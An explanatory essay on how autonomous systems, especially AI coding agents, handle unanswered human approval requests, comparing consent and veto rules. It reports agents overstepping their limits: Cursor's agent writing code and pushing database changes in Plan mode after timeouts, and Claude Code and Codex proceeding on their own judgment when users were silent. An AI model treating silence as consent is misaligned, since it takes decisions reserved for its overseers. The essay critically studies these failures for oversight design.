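# Response timeouts in autonomous systems that ask a human to decide

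## What a response timeout has to settle

Many autonomous systems ask a person to make certain decisions, and sometimes the person doesn't answer. A timeout is the point at which the system stops waiting. Someone has to decide in advance when that point comes and what happens next. The problem arises in office software, AI coding agents, cars that hand control back to a driver, air defence and industrial plant.

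Suppose a software agent looks after the payment service of an online shop. At 12:40 it finds a fault that makes one in fifty card payments fail. It writes a fix, which passes the automated tests. The shop's rules require a human to approve changes to the live service, so the agent asks the operator on duty whether to deploy the fix now. She left for lunch at 12:35, and payments keep failing while the request waits on her screen. But the fix could contain a mistake that the tests missed, and deploying it might then stop every payment.

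### Five choices

Whoever set up the agent made five choices about this situation, perhaps without noticing some of them.

One question is when the clock starts. The simplest choice is when the agent sends the request, because that time is known for certain. But if the request goes out at 12:40 while the operator is at lunch, the clock counts her lunch as thinking time. Starting the clock when she opens the request is fairer to her, but if she never opens it, the clock never starts. A user of Cursor, an AI coding tool, described a related problem in a bug report, *ACP MCP client should reset JSON-RPC tool-call timeout on notifications/progress*. Cursor allowed about 60 seconds for each call to an outside tool, and the time the user spent on the approval screen seemed to count toward that limit.

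The next thing to settle is the response window, which is how long the system waits for a person to answer before it does something else. Using the same window for all requests is simple but usually wrong for most of them. HiveMQ's *Respond to a Feedback Request*, a manual page for an industrial data platform whose agents can ask permission to stop a production line, describes a separate timeout for each action. A person who opens a request sees how much time remains and what will happen when it runs out.

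The fallback action is what the system does when the timeout expires. HiveMQ offers three options: skip the action and record a refusal, skip it without recording one, or run it anyway, which the company advises where delay is riskier than the action. Other systems pass the question to someone else or move to a safe state. Skipping is often the cautious setting, but it can let a problem continue. In HiveMQ's sample request, an agent seeks approval for an emergency stop on a line with a defect rate of 12%. If the agent skips the stop, the line keeps turning out defective goods. Similarly, if the shop's agent does nothing, the payments keep failing.

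An extension is time added to the window after the request has gone out. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools, lets software restart the clock when the other side reports progress, because a progress report implies that work is under way. That rule covers software requests in general, most of which no person answers. For a person, the nearest thing to a progress report would be opening the request or starting to type. The Cursor user had tried progress reports with a test tool that sent one every 20 to 30 seconds while it waited for the user's input, but the call still failed at about 60 seconds. The standard permits the restart but does not require it, so Cursor was complying with the standard.

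The policy maximum is a limit on the total wait or the number of extensions, set in advance by whoever is responsible for the system. The Model Context Protocol is firmer about this limit than about restarting the clock. It recommends that software always enforce a maximum, whatever progress the other side reports, to limit the harm from a misbehaving client or server. A maximum is also useful because someone who opens a request and then gets called into a meeting can appear to be working on it for hours.

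A full set of choices for the shop might be to start the clock when the system sends the request, give the operator fifteen minutes to answer, add ten minutes if the operator has opened the request, ask the operator's deputy if the time runs out, and limit the total wait to forty minutes.

### Two errors

Suppose the shop had chosen a simpler rule, to wait fifteen minutes and then deploy. The agent deploys at 12:55. If it had waited until the operator returned at 1:05, she would have refused, because she knew that the bank was changing its own systems that afternoon.

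Suppose the shop had set no time limit and the operator had gone home ill instead of going to lunch. Payments would fail all afternoon while the agent waited for a reply that never came.

At 12:55 the agent cannot tell these two situations apart, because in both it has sent a request and received no reply. Adjusting the length of the window alone cannot fix both errors, because a longer window catches more late answers but delays the agent longer when no answer is coming.

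The wait cost is the harm done by leaving a decision unmade up to a given moment. In the shop, it climbs steadily with each failed payment. For an agent preparing a bid due at five o'clock, it may stay near zero all day and then jump. Whether further waiting is likely to bring an answer depends on the response rate, the chance per minute that a person who has not yet answered will answer now. For someone at lunch, the rate is close to zero for half an hour and then rises sharply. The likelihood of an answer also depends on utilisation, the share of an operator's time taken up by handling requests. An operator with forty other questions on her screen may be at her desk and still not reach this one.

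How much a missed answer matters depends on decision quality, the expected value of a decision made by a given person or system, including losses from its errors. Acting without the operator loses little if the agent decides such questions about as well as she does, but it may lose a great deal if she knows about the bank and the agent does not. Making refusal the fallback does not avoid this risk, because an agent that drops the correction at 12:55 has also decided without her, and the shop loses out if she would have said yes at 1:05.

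### Consent, veto and the 1978 scale

Under a consent rule, the system acts only if the person says yes, so silence blocks the action. Under a veto rule, the system acts unless the person says no in time. Aviation researchers call these management by consent and management by exception. Airbus built a consent rule into the A320, which would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until a pilot enabled the descent.

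*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that pilots strongly preferred management by consent, in which automation asks permission before acting. They most often cited control as the reason. They leaned more towards management by exception when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was not critical. About 78% said automation had surprised them at some point, which may help explain why they wanted to give permission first. A survey of preferences cannot establish which rule makes flying safer.

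Writing on AI often uses a different vocabulary, which sorts systems by whether the human is in, on, or out of the decision loop. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, define a human-in-the-loop system as one that takes no action without human approval, which is the consent rule. With a human on the loop, the system acts independently while a person receives status updates and gives guidance. This is close to a veto rule but looser, because the definition doesn't guarantee the person time to object before a particular action. With the human out of the loop, the system may get some guidance at the start and then works alone.

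In practice, a single setting can determine whether an action follows a consent rule or a veto rule. HiveMQ distinguishes controlled actions, which wait for a response, from supervised actions, which run immediately and ask for feedback only so that the agent can learn from it. A controlled action follows a consent rule if the default on timeout is to skip it, and a veto rule if the default is to run it. The question and buttons are the same in both cases, so an operator who does not read the line about what happens on timeout could easily mistake one rule for the other. A supervised action follows neither rule, because when the question appears it is too late to approve or stop the action.

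Both rules are on the best-known scale of automation, which Sheridan and Verplank devised while studying remotely controlled underwater vehicles and described in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). The scale has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. From level 2 to level 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. Level 5 is the consent rule, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and level 6 is the veto rule. From level 7 up, the person can't intervene before the computer acts. The computer reports afterward at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the human altogether.

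Most readers know level 6 as the one where the computer "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". That wording comes from a condensed list that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) includes both the condensed list and an excerpt from the 1978 table, slightly altered to include a reporting step from level 8. In the 1978 version, the computer selects an action and "informs the human in plenty of time to stop it".

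"Plenty of time" requires a window long enough for the person to stop the action, while "restricted time" requires only that the window end. A three-second window on a request that takes a minute to read would satisfy the later wording but not the earlier one. Neither wording gives a length for the window or a method for choosing one.

It would be unfair to expect much more of the scale, since its original title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Johnson and colleagues quote Sheridan's later remark that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. The scale distinguishes acting from not acting when the person is silent, and its 1978 wording touches on the length of the window, but it doesn't cover when the clock starts, extensions or a maximum. Johnson and colleagues also noticed that the 1978 wording implies a person who follows the computer's activity throughout,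 which the shop's operator isn't doing while at lunch. They noticed too that the table lists no function for stopping that activity, even though the person is supposed to be following it.

### Three kinds of silence

When the shop's request times out, the operator may have refused in a way the software didn't register as an answer, or she may never have seen the request. She may also have come back early and still be reading through the correction line by line.

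When a person hasn't answered by the timeout, what the agent should do next depends on why. If she has refused, the agent should drop the matter, since asking again is a nuisance at best. If she never saw the request, leaving it on the same screen for longer is of little use, and the agent would do better to try another channel or another person. If she is still thinking, she needs more time.

Software often merges these events. HiveMQ's first default, the typical one for controlled actions, records a refusal when nobody responds. The platform also records that the request timed out, and it passes both answers and timeouts to the agent to learn from. If the learning step ignores the difference, the agent learns from an operator's absence that the correction was unwelcome. HiveMQ notes that timeout records can reveal a pattern of requests sent when no operator was available. Requests could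 also go unseen because they appear on the page of the agent that raised them, there is no common inbox, and e-mail alerts reach people only if someone has switched them on for that part of the network.

Standards for AI agents have begun to separate some of the cases. When a tool asks the user for information, the Model Context Protocol allows three replies: accept, decline, and cancel, which means that the user dismissed the question without choosing. The Agent Client Protocol, which links coding agents to the programs people use them from, has the same three. This separates an explicit no from a closed window, which is better than recording both as refusals. But the Model Context Protocol's examples of cancelling include both pressing the Escape key and a browser failure, so the same reply can cover a person who read the question and dismissed it and a person who never saw it. A person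 who is still reading sends no reply, so the waiting software can't distinguish them from someone who is absent unless the screen reports that someone has opened the request. Even that report is weak evidence that someone is reading, because people sometimes open a request and then leave.

### Four views

Designers have taken four broad positions on what to do about an unanswered request, and each fits some systems better than others.

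Waiting until the person answers suits separate, weighty decisions that come far apart, such as planning a trajectory, which is Hobbs and Li's example of work where a human can approve every action. Acting when the window closes suits work that moves faster than people can approve it, or whose mistakes are easy to undo. Some AI coding agents have continued in this way after a question went unanswered. Moving to a safe state suits machines that stay dangerous while nobody decides and can reach a safer condition, like a car that slows to a stop when its driver ignores a request to take over. Calculating the waiting time for each request suits systems that send many similar requests, such as an office agent that reschedules meetings, because their records can be used to estimate how much is lost by waiting, how often people respond, and how good the person's and the system's decisions are.

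## Waiting until the person answers

The simplest response to silence is to keep the request pending until somebody replies. In the meantime, the agent neither takes the action nor records a refusal.

### The case for waiting

An agent that treats the shop operator's silence at 12:55 as a yes makes a decision that the shop's rules leave to a person. Treating it as a no also decides for her, though usually with less harm. The Model Context Protocol suggests that software might offer alternatives after an explicit no, and might ask again later if a user dismisses a question without choosing.

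Waiting also protects against irreversible mistakes. A late approval delays the work, but a deleted database may be gone for good. Anthropic says in the constitution for its Claude models that they should not take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if someone asks them to. If an explicit request is not enough to justify such an action, a missing reply can hardly justify it.

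Waiting for an answer is a workable rule only where delay does little harm, as in much office software. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people who build AI agents already in use or in pilots. Of the 53 who answered a question about speed, 66% said their system could take minutes or longer to respond, and 17% had set no limit. Of the 20 teams the researchers also interviewed, 15 had agents that could work in the background, some on hourly or overnight batches, and five needed responses in real time. These figures are only indirect evidence that agents can wait for people, because they measure how long people will wait for an agent. For example, an agent that can take ten minutes to process an insurance form may not be able to wait until Monday for a signature.

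### How software waits for days

A program waiting for an answer usually keeps running and often holds a connection open. If the machine restarts or the connection drops, the program may lose its progress. For long waits, engineers save the state of the workflow (the steps it has finished and the question it has asked) and let the process stop.

Temporal, which makes software for long-running processes, gives a worked example in *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*. A user asks an agent to delete all test data from a live database. A language model analyses the request and proposes an action. If the action looks risky, the workflow notifies a reviewer, records the request's identifier and pauses. It can stay paused indefinitely without using any compute. The reviewer's decision arrives as a signal, a message addressed to that workflow. The workflow checks that the signal's identifier matches the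 pending request, so that an approval for one request can't release another. Then it resumes and either carries out or cancels the action.

The design allows an indefinite wait, but the sample sets a five-minute limit. If no one decides in that time, the workflow ends with a timeout result and deletes nothing. A developer can change the limit by editing one setting, but anyone who copies the sample unchanged gets a system that may time out while the person is at lunch.

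Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes a similar method in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. The workflow issues a token and pauses until an approval application returns the token with the reviewer's answer. AWS also warns about agents that keep running while they wait. Its hosting service regularly checks that each agent is still running, and it ends the session after 15 minutes if the wait blocks the agent from replying to those checks.

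Saving the state keeps the agent's place in the task, but the systems it works with can change during the wait. By the time the shop's operator approves the fix the next morning, a colleague may have replaced the version of the payment service it was written for. After a long wait, the agent should rerun its tests before acting, and ask again if something important has changed. A reviewer who opens a request on Monday may also have forgotten what was happening on Friday. AWS advises storing the agent's reasoning, its data and the likely consequences of the action before notifying anyone.

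### Waiting compared with refusing

An unlimited wait and a refusal at the timeout both follow the consent rule, but they differ in what happens to a late answer.

Suppose the shop's operator comes back at 1:05 and wants the fix. If the request is still open, she approves it and the agent deploys the fix after 25 minutes of failed payments. If the agent recorded a refusal at 12:55, she has nothing to approve. Someone has to start the task again, and payments keep failing in the meantime.

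A refusal gives the task a definite end. The agent can release any files it had locked, take on other work and report that it didn't deploy the fix. If the agent waits indefinitely, the task is neither finished nor abandoned, and the absent operator may be the only person who knows about the request.

AWS recommends a time limit and a safe fallback if no one answers in time, which is typically to block the operation. Blocking works better for a request to delete data, where doing nothing preserves the data, than for the payment fix.

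### Questions that Cursor recorded as skipped

A system can also be meant to wait and fail to. In 2026, users of Cursor repeatedly reported that its agent asked a question, got no answer and carried on. (The product became Grok Build on 30 November, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).)

One report, *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code*, concerned a build dated 8 February. The user had chosen Plan mode, in which the agent should draft a plan without changing the code. When its questions timed out, the agent started implementing the plan and tried to push changes to a database. Cursor's staff called this a known issue, possibly an old bug that had returned. The best workaround they offered was to answer before the timeout.

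The most careful tests came from DevinBaillie (2026), in *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, using a build dated 15 April. One set of questions came back as skipped after about 44 seconds. DevinBaillie then ran eight more trials without submitting an answer, and all eight came back as skipped, after 18 minutes to more than three hours. Each time the agent received the message "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have". The agent couldn't distinguish this from a deliberate skip, because pressing Skip would have produced exactly the same message. Since the message included an instruction to continue, proceeding became the fallback action. In *Questionnaire timeout falsely treated as "skipped"*, another user called this a safety issue, because the agent would treat a timeout on an important question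 as consent.

Staff confirmed the bug and explained it to DevinBaillie. The wait depended on a live connection, which dropped when it sat idle for too long. The pending question then returned an empty result, which the software translated into the message about skipping. This explains why the delays varied so much. A saved-state design avoids this fault because its wait doesn't depend on an open connection.

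That may not have been the only cause. In *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, a staff member described the timeout as a default chosen to suit most users, but acknowledged that timeouts were reported as skips. In *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, staff told a user that recent builds, probably including the user's build of 15 June, no longer skipped questions automatically. The user found that the question timed out whether they left the form untouched, typed part of an answer, or selected an option without submitting it. Cursor may therefore have had both a deliberate timer and a connection fault.

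Some users tried to solve the problem by instructing the agent. DevinBaillie wrote a rule that told it to ignore the skip message, ask again in an ordinary chat message and end its turn. This worked, and staff called it sensible. But skizadi_yahoo, in *Problem with cursor skipping the questions*, had also told the agent to wait, and it still went ahead on a build of 25 June. Staff replied that a rule couldn't reliably prevent this, because the software could lose the waiting state. DevinBaillie's rule probably worked because ending the turn left no pending question to lose.

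The fix arrived in version 3.10, which must have shipped by 10 July, when Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor IDE* (2026) listed version 3.11. The software now keeps the connection alive while a question is pending, and if the connection drops anyway, the question stays open. Staff decided against a separate message for timeouts because they had removed the situation that called for one. That is reasonable as long as the fix works, but a separate message would have been an easy safeguard to add. If another fault produces an empty reply, the agent may again receive a message that the user chose to skip.

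### Idle agents

By August a user had reported the opposite problem, a session that appeared frozen, in *Freezes on "Asking Questions" During Long Runs*. Staff explained that the agent pauses at a question until the user answers or skips it.

The main objection to waiting is the delay. Suppose a developer starts a long job at six in the evening and goes home. At ten past six the agent asks which of two file formats to use. She sees the question at nine the next morning, so the job has been held up for almost fifteen hours by a choice she would have been happy to leave to the agent. Any other agents that needed the file have been idle too. AWS lists approval steps with no timeout and nobody else to ask as a common mistake, because the work stalls indefinitely when reviewers are away.

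Cursor's users disagreed about how much it matters that the agent waits for an answer. One wanted to be able to turn the timeout off, but still thought it useful for an agent left to work things out alone. In *Cursor Agent keeps skipping questions in plan mode*, a thread opened by Jeremy_Taylor (2026), a user who ran several sessions at once never wanted the agent to follow its own recommendation without confirmation. These users had different work in mind, which is a good reason to let people choose the setting for each task.

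Part of the remedy is to ask less often. Anthropic considers it a fault when Claude checks in more than a simple task needs. AWS suggests letting agents read data without approval and reserving the strictest review for actions such as payments and deletions. People are also less likely to approve requests out of habit when they get fewer of them.

For the questions that remain, a system can send the request to a second reviewer. In AWS's version, the workflow notifies another reviewer or a manager when a timer runs out. The agent still can't act until someone approves. At the shop, the deputy might get the request at 12:55 and approve it by one o'clock, while the operator is still at lunch.

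The deputy needs the authority to decide and enough knowledge to decide well. If only the operator knows that the bank is changing its systems, the deputy will probably approve a fix that she would have refused. The software also has to close the request for everyone once one person has answered. When Cursor left forms on the screen after the agent had moved on, some users filled them in and their answers had no effect. Reminding each reviewer a fixed number of times delays the point at which the list runs out, but the system still needs a rule for when nobody answers. In that case, AWS's recommended design usually blocks the action.

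The agent can also continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Cursor introduced this in version 2.4, as described in *Subagents, Skills, and Image Generation*. While a question is pending, its agent can read files, make edits or run commands, and it uses the answer when it arrives.

While it waits, an agent can work on tasks that don't depend on the answer. This works well if it can tell which tasks those are. If it has asked which of two database designs to use, it can safely improve the login page. But to write code that reads from the database, it has to guess the answer. The user can still choose the other design, but by the time they reply, that may mean throwing away an hour's work. It is safer for the agent to list the tasks that depend on the answer when it asks the question, and leave them alone until the user replies.

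### When nobody can answer in time

Waiting for a reply caused problems during a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that the cars wait until someone deals with the request, which usually happens promptly. The blackout affected nearly a third of the city. At about 5 p.m., the number of requests began to rise far above normal, and replies slowed down. Some cars stood at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

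Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo's cars in the affected area stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more and, under the regulator's definition, could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The total overstates the effect of slow replies because it includes stops caused by other drivers and ordinary traffic. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), so asking for confirmation was not a problem at most of them.

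Passing a request to a second reviewer doesn't help much when the same event makes hundreds of cars send requests at once, because the second reviewer is busy too. A car stopped at an intersection also has no other work to do while it waits, and it is in the way. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society published a commentary pointing out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them might mean moving particular cars first, which is hard if remote workers handle each car separately.

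Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed and that the problem was operational management. This is compatible with Waymo's explanation that it had set its confirmation rules during early deployment, when it had fewer cars, and was now revising them. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a blackout area so that cars there need to ask less often. These changes should shorten the queue, but a car still needs some other instruction for when its request goes unanswered.

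A spreading fault creates a similar difficulty even when there is only one request. Suppose the shop's payment fault doubles every ten minutes, from one payment in fifty at 12:40 to four in fifty at 1:00 and sixteen in fifty at 1:20. The deputy can solve the problem by answering at 12:45, but by 1:20 most of the damage has happened. The agent can write a report or test the fix again while it waits, but neither slows the fault. Saving the workflow's state lets the agent wait using few computing resources, but it doesn't help the customers whose payments are failing.

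When several parties share a deadline, the harm from waiting comes all at once, when the deadline passes. Suppose three firms are preparing a joint bid due at five o'clock, and one firm's agent needs its director to approve a price. While it waits, the agent can finish the rest of the bid and ask the director's deputy, if there is still time for the deputy to read the figures. But if neither has answered by five, all three firms lose the bid, even though nobody refused anything. An office agent that waits indefinitely to learn whether its user can attend a meeting causes a similar problem on a smaller scale, because everyone else invited has to wait too.

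## Acting when the person stays silent

Under a veto rule, the shop's agent would tell the operator at 12:40 that it will deploy the fix at 12:55 unless she objects. If she has gone home ill, customers' payments would fail for fifteen more minutes instead of all afternoon. The firms would submit their joint bid at five o'clock with a price no director had approved, but they could still win.

### The case for the veto rule

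Some delays do more harm than a wrong action. Suppose a fault stops one in fifty of the shop's payments, and the shop can spot and reverse a bad fix in three minutes. A fix that stops every payment for those three minutes does as much damage as 150 minutes of the original fault. If one fix in twenty is that bad, the average damage from deploying a fix equals seven and a half minutes of the fault. Waiting much longer than that for an operator who may not respond does more harm, on average, than deploying the fix without her approval.

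People would also approve most of what agents propose. OpenAI published an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions its coding agent Codex took inside the company. The agent needed no permission for 9,280 of them because they stayed within its sandbox, a restricted area. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval, but an automatic reviewer checked them instead and approved 713.

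A high approval rate can favor acting when the person stays silent. Let q be the chance that she would have approved, B the benefit lost if the system drops an action she wanted, and H the harm if it takes one she would have refused. Acting at the timeout is better than dropping the action when (1 − q) × H is less than q × B. At an approval rate of 713 in 720, acting is better unless H is more than about 100 times B.

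OpenAI's figure came from a machine reviewer, so it is only indirect evidence of what a person would have decided. An average also doesn't show how much actions differ. A wrongly renamed file takes a minute to fix, but wrongly deleting a customer database could easily do more than a hundred times as much harm as a correct deletion does good. The requests that go unanswered may not be typical either, because people tend to answer the easy ones first.

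The last argument is that attention is scarce. A person has to act on all 720 requests under a consent rule, but only on the ones she wants to stop under a veto rule, which might be seven. She still has to read the other 713 to find those seven, so the veto rule only saves her the work of responding to them. If she doesn't read them, she saves more time but no longer takes part in the decision.

### Run, skip or cancel

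HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight* sorts an agent's actions into three lanes. Autonomous actions run at once. Supervised actions wait for a reply and, if none comes, follow the timeout setting, which in HiveMQ's examples lets them run after five minutes. Controlled actions need explicit approval, and in the examples they are rejected after ten minutes without a reply. HiveMQ suggests the supervised lane for reversible changes, such as adjusting an alarm threshold, and the controlled lane for stopping a production line, deleting records or writing to customers.

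The pause before supervised actions contradicts the page on answering requests, which describes these actions as running immediately. The sample question for a supervised threshold change begins "I adjusted the threshold", but an agent that pauses first hasn't adjusted anything yet. An operator who reads that will reasonably conclude that it is too late to stop the change, and let the five-minute pause run out.

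By default, HiveMQ's software waits five minutes and then acts as if a person had approved. The company recommends explicitly setting controlled actions to reject on timeout, and it advises never relaxing the approval requirement for actions in its highest risk tier. Its test for the other tiers depends largely on whether someone can undo the action. It counts an action as reversible only if undoing it takes no second operation and leaves no lasting consequence. It also considers whether anything outside the platform will act on the result before it is undone. By that test, an e-mail to a customer is irreversible, even if its contents are minor.

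HiveMQ's advice for nights and weekends is harder to defend as oversight. When no one is on duty, it offers the option of running the action after a short timeout, instead of alerting someone on call or running the agent only in staffed hours, but only for actions that can tolerate going unapproved. If nobody is present to veto the action, the timeout only delays it. It would be more honest to put the action in the autonomous lane for those hours, so the records don't suggest that anyone had a chance to object.

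Agno's *Timeout*, part of the documentation for an agent-building framework, describes a similar choice with a more cautious default. A developer can have the workflow approve the step, skip it or cancel the whole run when time runs out. Agno recommends approving low-risk steps when delay would cause problems, skipping optional steps, and cancelling when going ahead without review would be unacceptable. The workflow cancels if the developer sets a time limit but no fallback, and waits if there is no time limit.

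Agno's examples automatically approve a draft e-mail about a team lunch after five minutes without a response, and cancel a deployment to a live service after two. The e-mail would fail HiveMQ's reversibility test, since the next step sends it. But a mistake about lunch does little harm, so reversibility can't be the only consideration.

Agno's fallback can also take effect well after the deadline. No timer runs in the background, so the fallback applies only when the program next tries to resume the workflow. If that doesn't happen until the next morning, the lunch e-mail goes out then.

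### Claude Code's sixty seconds

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can pause a task and use a tool called AskUserQuestion to ask the user to choose between options. In version 2.1.198, released on 1 July 2026, it no longer waited indefinitely for an answer. After 60 seconds without a response, according to nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* (2026), the software sent the model a message saying that the user might be away, with the instruction "Proceed using your best judgment based on the context so far."

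The software showed the countdown only for the last 20 seconds. Until then, the question appeared to have no time limit. If a user answered only some of a multi-part question and then left, the software submitted the partial answer and the model guessed the rest.

Anthropic's release notes for *v2.1.198* listed some thirty changes but not this one. They did include a comparable change, in which background agents save finished code and open a draft for review instead of stopping to ask. They also announced notifications for when a background session needs input, which address the same problem by calling the user back. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026) listed new internal settings for a countdown when the user is away from the keyboard, so people who inspected the software could find the timer, though most users had no reason to look.

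On 2 July a user named Aleksey Nogin reported the behaviour as issue 73125 on GitHub, where Anthropic takes bug reports. Within an hour another user posted an undocumented setting that controlled the timer. The issue drew 384 thumbs-up reactions and 143 comments, by nocode.tech's count. Version 2.1.199 came out while the issue was open, and the timer wasn't in its release notes either.

Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026) records that Anthropic reversed the default in version 2.1.200, released on 3 July. Questions would no longer continue automatically unless the user opted in, and this time Anthropic put the change at the top of the release notes.

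The opt-in version lets users choose 60 seconds, five minutes, ten minutes or never. Tsukuboshi (2026) explained in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* that the timer runs only while the user leaves the question untouched, and that when it runs out, the agent takes whichever option is already selected on the screen. The setting works only in a user's personal configuration, so a team can't turn it on for everyone through a shared project's files. Silence therefore counts as an answer only for users who agreed to that.

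Some users encountered the timer even after Anthropic had stopped enabling it by default. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again*, dated 9 July 2026, describes how the agent answered its own question three times while the user was still thinking about it. That user was probably running an older version. The designers had taken sixty seconds of silence as a sign that the user was away, but a person weighing two approaches to a program can easily take longer.

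### Why Anthropic added the timer

Thariq, the Anthropic engineer who made the change, explained on the forum Hacker News that people were giving models longer jobs as the models became more capable, and that users had complained about questions unexpectedly blocking those jobs. He said feedback inside Anthropic had been good, but apologised for releasing the timer without making it optional or listing it in the changelog. He added that the question tool had never been meant as a safety gate, although some users had come to treat it as one.

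The problem was real even for the blogger who criticised the change, who described in a reply leaving a job to run for hours and returning to find that Claude had stopped early on to ask something. Another user thought continuing was the right default because the models choose well enough and the user can correct them afterwards, which makes it easier to manage many agents at once. But one user was looking up the answer in the product's documentation on a second monitor, and by the time they turned back the agent had moved on.

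Some of this disagreement comes from using one dialog for different kinds of question. Someone replying to Thariq pointed out that the tool handles authorisation, missing information and preference, and that these shouldn't share a timeout policy. If the agent asks whether the user prefers tabs or spaces, it can pick one. If it asks for the address of a test server, it can't make up the answer, though it may be able to work on something else. If it asks whether to overwrite last month's data, it can't tell from the user's silence whether it has permission.

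Anthropic had exempted the clearest cases of authorisation. According to nocode.tech, the timer didn't apply to plan approvals or to the permission prompts that appear before the agent runs a command or edits a file. So if a user with ordinary settings walked away from a question about two designs, the agent would still wait for permission before doing anything restricted.

That helped less if the user had switched the prompts off or approved certain commands in advance, as people often do when they want an agent to work unattended. Suppose a developer has pre-approved the deployment command, and the agent asks whether to deploy to the test system or the live one. After a minute without an answer, it chooses the live one. No permission prompt appears because she has already allowed the command, so the question was her only remaining chance to stop the deployment.

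A user defending the timer replied that nobody should depend on such a question, and that limits on an agent have to come from outside it. This is a good argument about design, because the agent decides when to ask, and a developer who relies on its questions has no protection when it doesn't ask. It is a weaker defence of the release, because people had built checkpoints around a tool that waited, and Anthropic changed that behaviour without telling them.

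The question tool may matter more as permission prompts become rarer. Willison (2026) noted in *6 posts tagged "thariq-shihipar"* that Anthropic had made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In auto mode, an automatic check replaces the user in reviewing actions that would otherwise need permission, so users may see the agent's questions more often than its permission prompts.

Anthropic has since given users a way to keep an agent working without treating silence as approval. A setting added on 6 November 2026 immediately refuses any action that would have to wait for permission, according to Anthropic's changelog (2026). There is no response window, and the agent continues its turn by looking for another approach. Three days later, Anthropic also closed off an undocumented field that let other programs running Claude Code set a timeout on its questions.

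Recording a person's silence accurately is useful only if the fallback takes it into account. Cursor wrongly recorded a timeout as a deliberate skip. Claude Code's timer avoided this error by sending the model a message that nobody had responded, but the same message instructed the model to proceed, so the agent went ahead.

### Codex lets the model set the timer

OpenAI's Codex has a similar timer, but the model can set it separately for each question. Users had been seeing 60-second countdowns in Codex's Plan mode, and *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026), a guide the tool company Aident wrote under a pen name, traced the timer to an optional field called autoResolutionMs. If the model includes this field in a question, the program displaying the question may resolve it after the stated time. Otherwise, the question waits.

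In principle, letting the agent set a timer for each question is better than using one timer for everything. The agent could wait one minute for a choice of file name and indefinitely for a choice of database. But the agent then decides which questions the user can safely miss, and if it misjudges how important a question is, it will probably misjudge the timer too.

On 31 July 2026, a request for a setting to turn the behaviour off was still open in OpenAI's issue tracker. Some users had told the agent in its standing instructions never to set a timer, which worked for only some of them. Mercer recommended adding a small script that deletes the field before the question reaches the screen. According to a user in the discussion with Thariq, others had made their own versions of Codex, since much of its code is open.

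Codex, like Claude Code, separates timed questions from requests for permission. OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, a guide for developers who build Codex into their own products, explains that Codex sends a command or file change that needs approval to the user's program, which replies with accept or decline. Codex therefore has a consent rule for actions and, when the model chooses, something close to a veto rule for questions. If the user has turned approvals off, Codex has the same gap as Claude Code.

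### Patriot in 2003

Air defence is the classic case for a veto rule, because defenders may have only seconds to respond to a ballistic missile. The US Army's Patriot system has an automatic mode in which it fires at anything that meets its threat criteria unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. According to the board of inquiry findings that the UK Ministry of Defence published in 2004, Patriot's computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria for that classification were much broader than the threat from Iraq required, because they covered missiles from all over the world. The battery sent an electronic challenge that a friendly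 aircraft should answer. It received no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed, and the crew launched a missile.

A person decided to fire in this case, so it wasn't a pure example of a veto rule. But the crew had about one minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. Their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a full picture of the aircraft nearby. The board concluded that if they had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, giving them information they didn't have when they fired.

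On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The automatic mode played a more direct part in this case, according to Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, *Army of None* (2018). The launchers had been on standby, so the system could not fire. When a ballistic missile seemed to be approaching, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare for a decision about whether to fire. But the system was still in automatic mode, and it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

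The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and published a summary of its report in 2005. Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the board regarded its missile defence as a success. The board also found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators were trained to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile. With so many friendly aircraft passing so many radars, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen somewhere.

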